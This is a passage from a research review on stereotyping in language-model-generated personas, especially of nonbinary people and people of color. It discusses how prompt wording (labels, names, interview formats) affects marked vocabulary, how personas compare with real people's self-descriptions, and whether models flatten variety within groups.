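Other words have the same problem. "Black" is on GPT-4's list for Asian people, where it surely describes hair. "Blend" could refer to masculine and feminine styles, to two cultures, or to a person's culture and gender together. The last use would be a good candidate for an intersectional effect.

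### Other ways of measuring combined groups

Two well-known methods for studying combined groups don't isolate an interaction either. One is Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction, in which Charlesworth and colleagues scored words separately for race and gender. They used the two scores to place each word on a graph, with gender on one axis and race on the other, and counted the words in each quadrant.

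Researchers checked the procedure by comparing its results for 143 occupations with US labor statistics. It matched white men with 59% of the occupations, while 48% were actually mostly male and relatively white. Of the occupations with a clear gender and racial makeup, it put 69% in the correct quarter of the graph. The graph therefore reflects some real demographic differences, even though it doesn't measure the combination of race and gender itself. A second version uses whole sentences that name the combined group, so it could in principle detect an interaction. Researchers would still have to subtract what race and gender predict separately.

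The other method measures agency, meaning whether a text presents someone as leading and deciding or as caring and helping. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, had a November 2023 version of ChatGPT, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write biographies, professor reviews and reference letters. A classifier with 92% accuracy labeled each sentence as agentic or communal, and each group's score was the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. Black women had particularly low scores in the professor reviews by ChatGPT and Llama 3.

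Wan and Chang measured bias as the variance of these scores across groups and concluded that intersectional bias was remarkably higher than gender or racial bias. But the variance across combined groups includes the separate effects of race and gender. Suppose white men score 20, white women and Black men 10, and Black women 0. Being Black and being a woman each lower the score by 10, so there is no interaction. The variance is still 50 across the four groups, compared with 25 between men and women and 25 between white and Black people.

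A higher intersectional figure is therefore normal even without an interaction. ChatGPT's intersectional figure averaged 43.5, compared with 34.6 for gender and 25.1 for race. For all three models, the intersectional figure was lower than the sum of the other two. Black women may well get the least agentic descriptions, but these variances are no evidence of any cause beyond the separate effects of race and gender.

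### Studies that did test for an interaction

Researchers who test for interactions directly tend to find few of them. Rahul and colleagues had 13 open models rate 10,000 invented Indian people on 82 questionnaire items. Their method flagged 3.0% of the 738 pairs of identities, while the usual rule flagged 7.1%, and both flagged the same pair in only about nine cases per model. In every model, the largest group of interactions was between gender identity and sexual orientation, particularly for transgender people. These interactions reappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts, but their direction sometimes changed.

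Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used a difference of differences like the one above. They asked five small models, released in 2024 and 2025, to recommend films after conversations that hinted at the user's race and gender. With Llama 3 8B, hints that the user was Black rather than white raised the share of films stereotyped by race by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, but by 10 points when they suggested a man. Few such interactions between race and gender were statistically significant, and they varied from model to model. Overall, two kinds of hints together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

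Interactions also appear in hiring tests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that in two versions of Google's Gemini, the effect of gender on résumé scores differed among Black, Hispanic and white candidates. The p-values were 0.023 and 0.029, but the tests were exploratory and covered several models, so a few results like these could be chance.

Some interactions may arise because a model largely ignores one of the identities. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models' simulated survey answers with those of real Americans. Among real people, a combined group's opinions were roughly the sum of what each identity contributed separately. In the simulations, for 75% to 82% of groups, one identity alone predicted a two-identity persona's answers better than the sum did. The models tended to ignore race and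 religion.

None of these studies measured the words in personas of nonbinary people of color, but their results are a reason to look for negative interactions as well as positive ones. GPT-4's personas in the 2023 study were short, so if it used many words to describe a nonbinary person's gender, it had fewer left for heritage. That could be one reason "heritage" is missing from its lists for nonbinary people of color. Anyone could test this on the published personas by comparing how much race affects the use of "heritage" in personas of nonbinary people and in those of men.

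## Whether the wording of the prompt produces the vocabulary

Nearly all the marked words so far came from prompts that label the person outright, such as "an Asian woman". If a model writes much less about identity when the prompt conveys the same race and gender another way, the label itself must produce some of the vocabulary. Marlene Lutz and colleagues tested this in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, the study whose word lists include white nonbinary people.

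### Nine prompts for one person

Lutz and colleagues began with 47 earlier papers in which researchers had language models play people from various social groups. The prompts differed in how they gave the model its role and in how they conveyed the person's identity. Labels appeared in 26 of the papers and names in only four. Lutz and colleagues combined three ways of assigning the role with three ways of conveying identity. For a Hispanic nonbinary person (the study uses "Hispanic"), the nine prompts look like this:

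| | Label | Category and label | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "You are a Hispanic nonbinary person" | "You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'nonbinary'" | "You are a person named Mx. Garcia" |
| Third person | "Think of a Hispanic nonbinary person" | "Think of a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'nonbinary'" | "Think of a person named Mx. Garcia" |
| Interview | The person has told an interviewer that they are a nonbinary person and Hispanic | The person has answered "nonbinary" to a question about gender and "Hispanic" to one about race | The person has told an interviewer that their name is Mx. Garcia |

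Each prompt asks for a self-description or for a social media username and bio. A second version of each prompt changes incidental wording, such as using "Act as" instead of "You are". For the name prompts, the researchers chose ten surnames per racial group and put "Mr.", "Ms." or the gender-neutral "Mx." in front of them.

The researchers collected 100 answers for each group from every version, for a total of 27,000 self-descriptions and 27,000 bios per model. The five models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B (both 2024), the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B (2024) and OLMo-2-32B (2025), and Google's Gemma-3-27B (2025). The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Before counting words, the researchers removed any that repeated the identity given in the prompt. They also discarded answers in which the model refused or described itself as an AI.

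### Names and interviews cut the marked words

Lutz and colleagues counted marked words with Cheng and colleagues' test, then used a regression to estimate how each feature of the prompt changed the count. The table's first column of figures shows the predicted count for self-descriptions of a Hispanic nonbinary person when the prompt is direct and uses a label. The other columns show how much the count changes with a different prompt.

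| Model | Marked words with a direct label | Change with a name | Change with category and label | Change with an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.4 | −14.2 | −6.3 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0 | −6.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 14.8 | −5.6 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10.6 | −4.5 | −2.9 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | −18.9 | −5.1 | −15.3 |

All fifteen changes are statistically significant. The switch to "Act as" and similar rewording had a significant effect in only one model, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few incidental words.

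The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their directions, because the regression subtracts the same number of words for every group. For example, it predicts about −7 marked words in OLMo-2-32B's bios of white men when the prompt uses names and an interview format. The regression also can't show whether the descriptions of nonbinary personas changed as much as the others. For nonbinary personas, Lutz and colleagues also measured the share of self-descriptions that contained words like "gender" and "identity". That share fell with names and with interviews in all five models.

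Gaps between groups narrowed too. Using names instead of labels lowered the standard deviation of the marked-word count across the fifteen groups by 3.2 to 11.4 words, depending on the model, and using interviews lowered it by 2.6 to 10.0. But gaps tend to shrink whenever the counts do. In Llama-3.3-70B's self-descriptions, names cut the predicted average from about 28 marked words to 14 and the standard deviation from about 14 to 8, so the groups were no closer together relative to the average.

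Lutz and colleagues also conclude that nonbinary personas had the most marked words and the least varied text. The evidence for the lack of variety is stronger. To measure variety, they turned each text into an embedding and averaged the distances between all the texts for a group. With self-descriptions and bios combined, texts about nonbinary people were significantly less varied than those about men in four of the five models, but had significantly more marked words only in OLMo-2-7B. The lack of variety is a sign of flattening, and a response wouldn't need to be flattened to be relevant to the prompt.

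Some of the drop in marked words could come from shorter answers to the name and interview prompts, because the regression doesn't account for length. Self-descriptions, which are longer than bios, had 4 to 16 more marked words, depending on the model. The researchers also discarded answers that broke out of the role, which made up as much as 100% of Gemma-3-27B's answers for some combinations of prompt and group, especially interviews and nonbinary people. But marked words also fell in Llama-3.3-70B and both OLMo models, which broke role in at most 2.4% of answers.

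### Answers in Spanish

All the prompts were in English, but the models sometimes answered in another language when writing as Hispanic people. Overall, this happened in up to 10.5% of texts about Hispanic personas and in no more than 0.8% for any other racial group, but some prompts produced much higher rates. OLMo-2-32B wrote 72.2% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language when the prompt was direct and used a label, and 98.8% when it used a label in the third person. When the prompt used a name or an interview, the rate was zero or close to it.

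Lutz and colleagues interpret this as the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, which treats members of a minority as outsiders no matter how long their families have lived in a country. An occasional Spanish phrase in a bio is unsurprising because many Hispanic Americans mix English and Spanish online, but it is much harder to defend a model answering an English question almost entirely in Spanish.

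The Spanish also distorts the word counts. The most frequent marked words for Hispanic men include "la", "mi" and "que", which mean "the", "my" and "that". They count as marked because they are Spanish, and they don't show how the model portrays Hispanic men. This probably explains part of the high count for Hispanic personas and part of the improvement with names, which nearly eliminated the Spanish.

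Something similar happens when models write code. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), answers for Brazilian personas contained an average of 1.77 identity markers, mostly greetings and text in the person's native language, compared with 1.10 for Indian personas. Answers for nonbinary personas averaged 0.89 markers, about half as many as those for men (1.79) or women (1.77). So the label "nonbinary" doesn't make models write more about identity in every task.

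### Did the model notice the name?

If names produce fewer marked words than labels, the model may be stereotyping less, or it may not have connected the name with a race or gender. The interview results avoid this problem because two of the three interview prompts state the person's race and gender. The named personas also started with fewer marked words, which left less room for a decrease, so they are unlikely to account for the whole drop. The wording of a prompt therefore matters even when the identity is explicit.

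The interview format may work because the interviewee has already given their gender and race by the time the interviewer asks for a self-description. Repeating them would break another of Grice's maxims, quantity, which is to give no more information than the conversation needs, so the answer should move on to something else. The direct prompt gives the model only the label to work with. This explanation would support reading some of the marked words as a response to the prompt. But the interview format may also steer models toward the style of real interviews, and Lutz and colleagues didn't test why it works.

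There is good evidence that models often miss an identity signaled by a name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models requests for medical, salary or legal advice, along with a hint of the user's race, then asked them whether the user was Black, white or unknown. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, are also in Lutz and colleagues' study.

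| How the prompt conveyed that the user was Black | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | OLMo-2-7B (2024) | GPT-5.2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7% to 11.2% | Almost never | 8.6% to 35.6% |

Each figure is the share of these prompts for which the model answered "Black", and each range covers three lists of names. OLMo-2-7B answered "white" for nearly everyone whose race the prompt didn't state. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the advice differed significantly according to the race the model inferred, and in those seven the inferred race had a larger effect than the race the researchers had tried to convey.

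*AgentFairBench* (2026) gave four models 30 names, one at a time and with no other information, and every model identified the intended race every time. Models can evidently identify the race these names suggest, but they often don't use that information when the name accompanies another request. However, Tonneau and colleagues used first names in requests for advice, and a surname may have more influence when the model has to play the person.

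Lutz and colleagues' classifier results can help here. Each classifier had to decide whether a text was about one particular group, so always answering "no" would be right about 93.3% of the time. For self-descriptions from direct prompts, their regression predicts the following average accuracy:

| Model | With labels | With names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 94.8% | 93.5% |

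Llama-3.3-70B evidently inferred something about the group from the names, since its texts were still fairly easy to sort by group. OLMo-2-7B's texts about named people were almost impossible to sort, as one would expect if the model treated nearly everyone as white.

Lutz and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B had the fewest marked words and some of the most varied text, while Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worst. They conclude that larger models are not necessarily better. But a model whose output barely reflects the person's identity will also have few marked words. The researchers also used each developer's recommended randomness settings, which may partly explain the differences in variety between models.

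OLMo-2-7B also came closest to real Americans' answers to survey questions, but this does not necessarily show that it represents groups well, because the comparison used whole distributions of answers and so penalized overconfidence. Llama-3.3-70B gave a single answer a probability above 99.9% on 88% of questions, so it could not match the spread of answers from a divided public even when it picked the most popular one. The survey also had no data on nonbinary or Middle Eastern people.

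### What "Mx. Garcia" conveys

"Mx." is a particularly weak signal that someone is nonbinary. People also use it when they don't want a title to reveal their gender, and *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) describes nonbinary people as adopting it "to eliminate gendering". Someone who chose the title may therefore want a self-description that doesn't mention gender. The third-person prompts add a hint by asking how "they" would describe "themselves", but in the direct and interview prompts with names, the title is the only hint.

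Most nonbinary people may not use the title "Mx." The Gender Census (2025), an annual online survey of people who don't fit solely into the category of man or woman, asked what title they would want on a letter. Of 43,096 respondents, 42.6% wanted no title, 14.7% wanted "Mx.", down from 32% in 2015, and 11.0% wanted "Mr." Respondents found the survey through social media and word of mouth, and three quarters were 30 or younger, so the figures may not hold for nonbinary people in general.

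First names don't solve the problem. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for at least some combinations of race and nonbinary gender, researchers have no established list of first names that suggest both. It used unisex names such as Riley and Quinn instead, but most people with unisex names are men or women.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025 on eight kinds of request, including medical questions and political writing. Models treated nonbinary users differently from men, women or both in six of the eight, most often when the prompt stated the user's gender. Unisex names produced no significant differences. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the names may not have conveyed a nonbinary gender. If so, the drop in gender words for "Mx." personas is weak evidence about whether models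 stereotype nonbinary people less.

Surnames can also suggest national origin. Lutz and colleagues' ten names for Black people include Jeanbaptiste, Pierrelouis and Jeanlouis, which are common in Haitian families, and Diallo, Kamara and Mensah, which are West African. The models sometimes described people with these names as residents of France. One persona of "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" was a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris. If "resilience" appears less often with these names, that may be because the models are no longer describing a Black American. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews many such problems with inferring identity from names, including systematic errors and cultural insensitivity.

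Names associated with white people may convey no race at all. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave four models résumés with a name, pronouns and a line about the candidate's affiliations. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates as intended in at least 98.5% of answers. They identified white candidates as intended in only 8%, and most of the other answers were that they couldn't tell. The line for white candidates mentioned an alumni network and local volunteering, which could apply to anyone. An equivalent hint is hard to write for an unmarked group because people rarely signal membership in it.

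Lutz and colleagues released their data, so researchers could check how often the "Mx." texts describe a nonbinary person. Counting marked words only in those texts would work for "heritage", but not for "gender", because a text usually has to mention gender to show that someone is nonbinary. A better method would be to ask the model for the person's race and gender after it writes each text. Researchers could then compare only the named and labeled personas whose race and gender the model identified correctly.

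### Other bias results that depend on the wording

Results outside persona studies also depend on how the prompt signals identity. Tonneau and colleagues compared Black and white users in nine combinations of model and task, signaling race through names, dialect, past conversations and labels. In eight of the nine, at least one cue suggested that Black users got better outcomes and another suggested that they got worse ones, both by more than the margin of error. The same happened in eight of nine comparisons between men and women. Using only one cue for race would have given a different result from the majority of cues about a third of the time.

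The difference between names and labels was even larger in Weeber and colleagues' results. They made 24 comparisons, testing for differences by age, gender or race in each of the eight kinds of request. Names in the system prompt (instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's message) produced significant differences in one comparison, and labels in the user's message produced them in 20. Past conversations with real people, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue, produced them in nine. A study that relies on labels may therefore exaggerate how differently models treat people in ordinary conversations, and one that relies on names may miss real differences.

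A label may well be the most realistic prompt for personas, since someone who wants a story about a Latine nonbinary character will probably ask for one in those words. So the label results are a fair guide to what that person would get.

Even the mention of gender can change a result. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models from 2023 and 2024 prompts about people with physical traits such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it included an explicit instruction, then compared how likely the models were to use "he", "she" or "they". For two versions of a prompt, the shift is

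½ × ( |change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"| )

where each change is the difference between the pronoun's probabilities in the two versions. Suppose "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while "she" rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and "they" from 0.3 to 0.6. The shift is half of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.4, which means that 40% of the probability has moved to a different pronoun.

Most of the models had an average shift of about 0.5. "They" became more likely and "he" less likely when the prompts looked more like a test of gender bias. Gao and Kreiss also made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests. The bias scores changed significantly, and some reversed direction.

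Some of Gao and Kreiss's prompts changed the question as well as the framing. One version asked for "the word" that comes to mind and another for "the gendered pronoun", so different answers are to be expected. Gao and Kreiss think the models may have learned that text about gender bias uses "they" more often, and don't claim that the models know they are being tested.

Lutz and colleagues found that "a person of gender 'nonbinary'" produced fewer marked words than "a nonbinary person" in all five models, even though it contains the word "gender". This doesn't fit the idea, which the results above might suggest, that any mention of gender increases gender-related vocabulary. Perhaps the models elaborate less because the first wording reads more like a form.

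### Rewording as a remedy

Lutz and colleagues recommend the interview format for researchers who use models to simulate people, and consider using names promising but ethically fraught. The interview is the better choice for nonbinary personas because it can state the person's gender. When a prompt uses a name instead, the marked words can disappear because the model no longer describes a nonbinary person. Some participants in Gaba and colleagues' interviews were already offended when ChatGPT's stories left them out.

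The interview format made some models break role more often. Lutz and colleagues expect that moving the description of the person to the system prompt would help, particularly with Gemma-3-27B, but they didn't test this. They also didn't ask readers whether the interview personas seemed less stereotyped.

Rewording a prompt changes one conversation, not the model. Most people who ask for a character won't know about the interview format, so they will get the personas that labels produce unless the developer changes the model or rewrites their prompts before the model receives them. Gao and Kreiss similarly warn that a model's response to a well-chosen prompt does not show that its bias has been removed.

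It is also unclear whether either remedy is still needed, or still works, on current models. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) covers personas from twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and finds that gay, lesbian and bisexual characters cluster in a narrow set of occupations. But it examines traits such as occupation and interests and does not use the marked-words test. No published study appears to have repeated that test for nonbinary groups on models released in 2026.

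## Whether people in these groups describe themselves the same way

It is hard to fault a model for mentioning heritage and gender when it describes Latine nonbinary people if they often do so themselves, but the marked words look much more like stereotyping if their self-descriptions are mostly about work and family. Researchers have compared models' personas with people's self-descriptions several times for race, but rarely for nonbinary people, and apparently never for nonbinary people of color.

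### Describing yourself and imagining being someone else

In *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) asked Black and white Americans to answer a set of prompts twice, once as themselves and once imagining they were someone of the same gender but the other race. They recruited the participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

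The researchers trained classifiers to tell the real self-descriptions from the imagined ones. Known stereotypes were among the best clues that a writer was imagining another race, and white participants stereotyped and generalized more than Black participants. Cheng and colleagues reused these texts and reported that the white participants' portrayals of Black people contained the most stereotypes of the four sets.

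A language model writing as a Black woman is in much the same position as the participants who imagined being another race. It has to rely on what others have written about Black women, and many of those writers are not Black women themselves.

Cheng and colleagues compared the human texts with GPT-4's and text-davinci-003's personas of Black and white people. They calculated the percentage of words in each text that appeared in Ghavami and Peplau's 2013 lists of Black and white stereotypes. The models used more of these words than people did, but only the ones that sound positive, while people drew on a wider range.

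The higher total is weak evidence that models stereotype more than people do. Words like "tall" probably helped text-davinci-003's white personas score higher than its Black ones on the list of stereotypes about Black people, so the models' higher total may come partly from writing more about bodies.

It also covers only two of the five races in the 2023 study and has no nonbinary group, so it can't show whether Asian nonbinary people would use "identity" or "traditional" to describe themselves.

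### An audit of 1,512 personas

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared people and models across more racial groups. They asked 141 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe yourself" and "Please describe your average day", without mentioning AI. After removing answers that seemed to be AI-generated, they had 756 texts from 126 people: 28 Black, 26 Asian, 23 white, 22 American Indian or Alaska Native, 21 Hispanic, and 6 multiracial or other.

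GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. The first of four prompts gave only the participant's race. The second added age, the third added gender, and the fourth added occupation, nationality and relationship status. Using each prompt with each model for all 126 participants produced 1,512 personas. The researchers collected the last of them in May 2025.

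They looked for marked words with the same log-odds test as Cheng and colleagues, using white people as the default. The table shows five of the top words for each group.

| Group | Models' words | People's words |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, community, resilience, uplift, jazz | skills, analytical, friends, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, heritage, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival, native |
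| Asian | heritage, immigrant, parents, expectations, kimchi | learning, math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela (grandmother), salsa, arroz (rice), roots, heritage | technical, science, god, design, freedom |
| White | midwest, hiking, kids, town, husband | husband, home, southern, house, children |

The models wrote about ancestry, food and community, while people wrote about work, study, faith and pastimes. The models' word lists are closest to the human ones for white people. "Native" is the only word in the published human lists that names a race. This fits poorly with distinctiveness theory, which predicts that people in a minority will mention what sets them apart.

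Some of the words people used to describe themselves, such as "math" and "anime" for Asian people, would probably look like stereotypes if a model had written them. But the test treats every word as a separate draw, so one or two of the 26 people could have put "anime" on the list by repeating it.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the models. Every prompt specified a race, and the shortest specified nothing else, while the questions to participants didn't mention race. The instructions also called for at least 500 words per answer, or 3,000 in total, but the survey took no more than 30 minutes. Hardly anyone can have written that much in that time, and shorter answers leave less room to mention heritage.

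The longest prompt is the best test because it included the person's job and relationship status, which the model could have written about instead. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that race remained the main theme even with this prompt. For race, this result is the strongest evidence that marked words such as "heritage" and "resilience" don't simply reflect how people describe themselves.

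The models also described every racial group more positively than people did. On a scale from −1 to +1, a sentiment program gave the Hispanic personas an average score of 0.81 and the Hispanic participants' descriptions 0.48.

To measure variety, the researchers averaged the distances between the embeddings of a group's texts, as Lutz and colleagues did. They also calculated a score that they call novelty:

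novelty = 2 × | average distance within the group − average distance among all texts |

A high score usually means that a group's texts resemble each other much more than texts in general do, as when a model has a stock way of writing about the group. The next table gives results for prompts that stated only race.

| Group | Variety, models | Variety, people | Novelty, models | Novelty, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
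| White | 1.684 | 1.917 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 | 0.172 | 0.015 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 | 0.246 | 0.051 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 | 0.334 | 0.015 |

The texts people wrote were about equally varied in all five groups, but the models varied their white personas far more than the others. The variety scores are only useful for comparison, because the researchers must have used a different scale from the published formula, which could hardly give an average above 1 for this many texts.

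As expected, the personas were less varied than the people. All 28 Black personas from a model came from the same short prompt, while the 28 Black participants had different jobs and families. But the prompts for white personas were equally short, so the short prompts don't explain the difference between racial groups.

More detailed prompts closed about a third of the gap between models and people in variety and 40% of the gap in novelty. From the shortest prompt to the longest, average variety rose from 1.621 to 1.713, compared with 1.910 for people, and average novelty fell from 0.453 to 0.314, compared with 0.105 for people.

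Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the whole pattern "algorithmic othering", meaning that models make minority identities highly visible while making the people who have them less authentic. Only two of the 126 participants were nonbinary, and the researchers report results by race alone, so the audit doesn't show how nonbinary people describe themselves.

### What nonbinary people wrote

The best evidence on this question comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). The researchers collected answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities, and from four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They queried the models in July and August 2023 and told them to speak from the perspective of a person with a given identity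 living in America.

For each identity, some participants answered as members of the group, and others, who were outsiders, imitated a member. This let the researchers check whether a model sounded more like members or outsiders. In one of their six measures, they compared each model answer's distance from the most similar member answer with its distance from the most similar outsider answer. They first removed explicit identity words so that the labels wouldn't affect the result.

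One question asked what it is like to be a person of that identity in American society today. Two others asked for political opinions on topics such as immigration. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for the first question and 48 for the political ones. The table shows in how many of these the models were significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity | What it is like (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
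|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| White person | 23 | 15 |

For nonbinary people, two thirds of the comparisons favored the outsiders on both kinds of question. The 16 or 32 findings are not independent, because the six measures reuse the same answers, but chance alone would rarely produce so many.

When asked about being nonbinary, the models tended to describe the same hardship, having one's pronouns ignored, and wrote as if every nonbinary person used "they". The nonbinary participants' answers varied more. One wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Another complained of misconceptions about who qualifies as nonbinary.

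Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the training data. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so an outsider may well have written a phrase like "nonbinary person". They suggest that outsiders discuss nonbinary people a great deal. White people seldom comment on their own race, so much of the text about whiteness may also come from others. If this is right, the problem isn't limited to marked groups. Indeed, the result for white people on the first question was the worst of the three.

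The explanation also fits the results when the researchers used names instead of labels. Names such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the models' answers as Black men and women closer to those of real Black participants. The researchers did not try this for nonbinary people, whose gender a name seldom reveals.

These results don't show whether "identity" is a fair word to use in a nonbinary persona. Asking people what it is like to be nonbinary makes gender relevant to every answer, whereas asking them to describe themselves does not. The researchers also didn't divide nonbinary participants by race. In tasks where identity mattered little, such as rewriting a message more positively, the models' personas differed very little and weren't clearly closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' own.

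Outsiders' views of nonbinary people are also sometimes less flattering than the personas. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez used survey questions about social perceptions, and report that people and language models alike answered with more negative stereotypes of these minorities. A model that writes warmly about a nonbinary character may still reproduce negative stereotypes when answering survey questions about how society sees nonbinary people.

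### Too little variety for everyone, or only for some?

Researchers use "flattening" for two findings. One is that a model's answers vary less than people's do. The other is that this loss of variation is greater for marked groups.

There is good evidence that models' answers vary less than people's. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found this in all four models they tested, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When they sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo typically covered only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't close the gap. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 was producing nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

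*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) shows the same problem in survey answers. It compares GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama with a national election survey, dividing respondents into many demographic subgroups. In 40% of the real subgroups, more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer on abortion, compared with 80% of the subgroups in both models.

The evidence that marked groups lose more variety is weaker. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each in July 2023. The texts were about men and women from four American racial groups, in 13 formats such as biographies and horror stories. The researchers measured how similar the texts from each prompt were by comparing the embeddings of every pair.

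Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about white Americans were. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The overall difference between women and men was only 0.037.

This is one of the few studies to test for an interaction between race and gender, and it found one. Texts about Hispanic women were about 0.13 standard deviations more alike than texts about Hispanic men, but there was no such difference between texts about white women and white men. For African and Asian Americans, the difference was about 0.01. Even differences this small were statistically significant because the analysis included almost 13 million pairs of texts. The analysis treated the pairs as independent observations, although each text appeared in 499 of them, so the effect sizes matter more than the p-values.

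The differences between racial groups remained when Lee and colleagues produced the embeddings in six other ways. But all six used encoder models, which are language models and can be biased themselves. An encoder might treat two stories about Asian Americans as more alike than they are.

*Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoids encoders by having GPT-4 give answers of a single word or expression about 18 features of situations. The measure in the title is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

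probability of differentiation = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … )

where each *p* is the share of one particular answer. If 70% of the answers are "home" and 30% are "work", the result is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.42. Across five experiments, the differences between groups changed a great deal with the feature and the wording of the prompt. The paper suggests that encoders may have caused some of the bias in earlier studies.

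A one-word answer leaves much less room for a stock story than a 30-word one, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier one. But a single prompt or encoder isn't enough to show that a model describes marked groups with less variety. The study of 52,000 texts had no nonbinary group. The best evidence about nonbinary people comes from Lutz and colleagues, who found that texts for nonbinary people were less varied than those for men in four of five models. That result also depends on embeddings.

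### Models that tie answers too closely to identity

Two studies from 2026 look at both the differences between groups and the variety within them. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people abstract art and inkblots, which have no agreed meaning. Some participants named the objects, concepts and emotion that an image brought to mind. Others predicted what members of a group, such as women or men, would name. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B did both tasks, answering the first in a role such as "You are a woman".

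The researchers then had a model guess from each set of words whether it came from, or was meant for, a woman or a man. A guesser with no useful information would be right half the time. These are the results with GPT-4o mini as the guesser:

| Who answered | Own answer, or answer in a role | Prediction about women or men |
|---|---|---|
| People | 53.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 59.9% | 90.4% |

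Women and men saw much the same things in the images, but people expected them to differ, and the models' guesses differed even more by gender. Llama-3.2-11B's guesses had mostly lower percentages but a similar pattern. In every condition, the models' answers were less varied than people's.

People's predictions exaggerated small tendencies in the real answers. The models' predictions matched neither the real differences nor the models' own answers in the first task, so Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination". This mismatch persisted even after they trained the models further on participants' answers.

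The first column gives some support to the relevance reading. Telling GPT-4o mini that it was a woman hardly affected how it described an inkblot, where gender has no obvious bearing. The stereotypes appeared when the prompt asked about women as a group. "Describe a Latine nonbinary person" is arguably closer to that second task, because it asks the model to describe a group rather than answer as a member of it. But the study included only women and men, and the effect of a role wasn't always small, since extrovert and introvert roles were easy to tell apart.

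Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how closely survey answers follow identity. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked how each person would answer. The questions came from the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For both models and people, the researchers calculated

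η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

The share of variation in answers explained by a person's group is 0 if the group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if it determines the answer. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the models' answers, they explained up to 67%. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explained about 10% of the variation among real Americans and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

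These are extreme cases. Typically, identity explained 3 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers to the American survey than in people's answers. The most extreme examples concern politics, not race or gender, and the studies have no results for nonbinary people. But all four models exaggerated, and the more capable Sonnet 4.6 did so more than Haiku 4.5.

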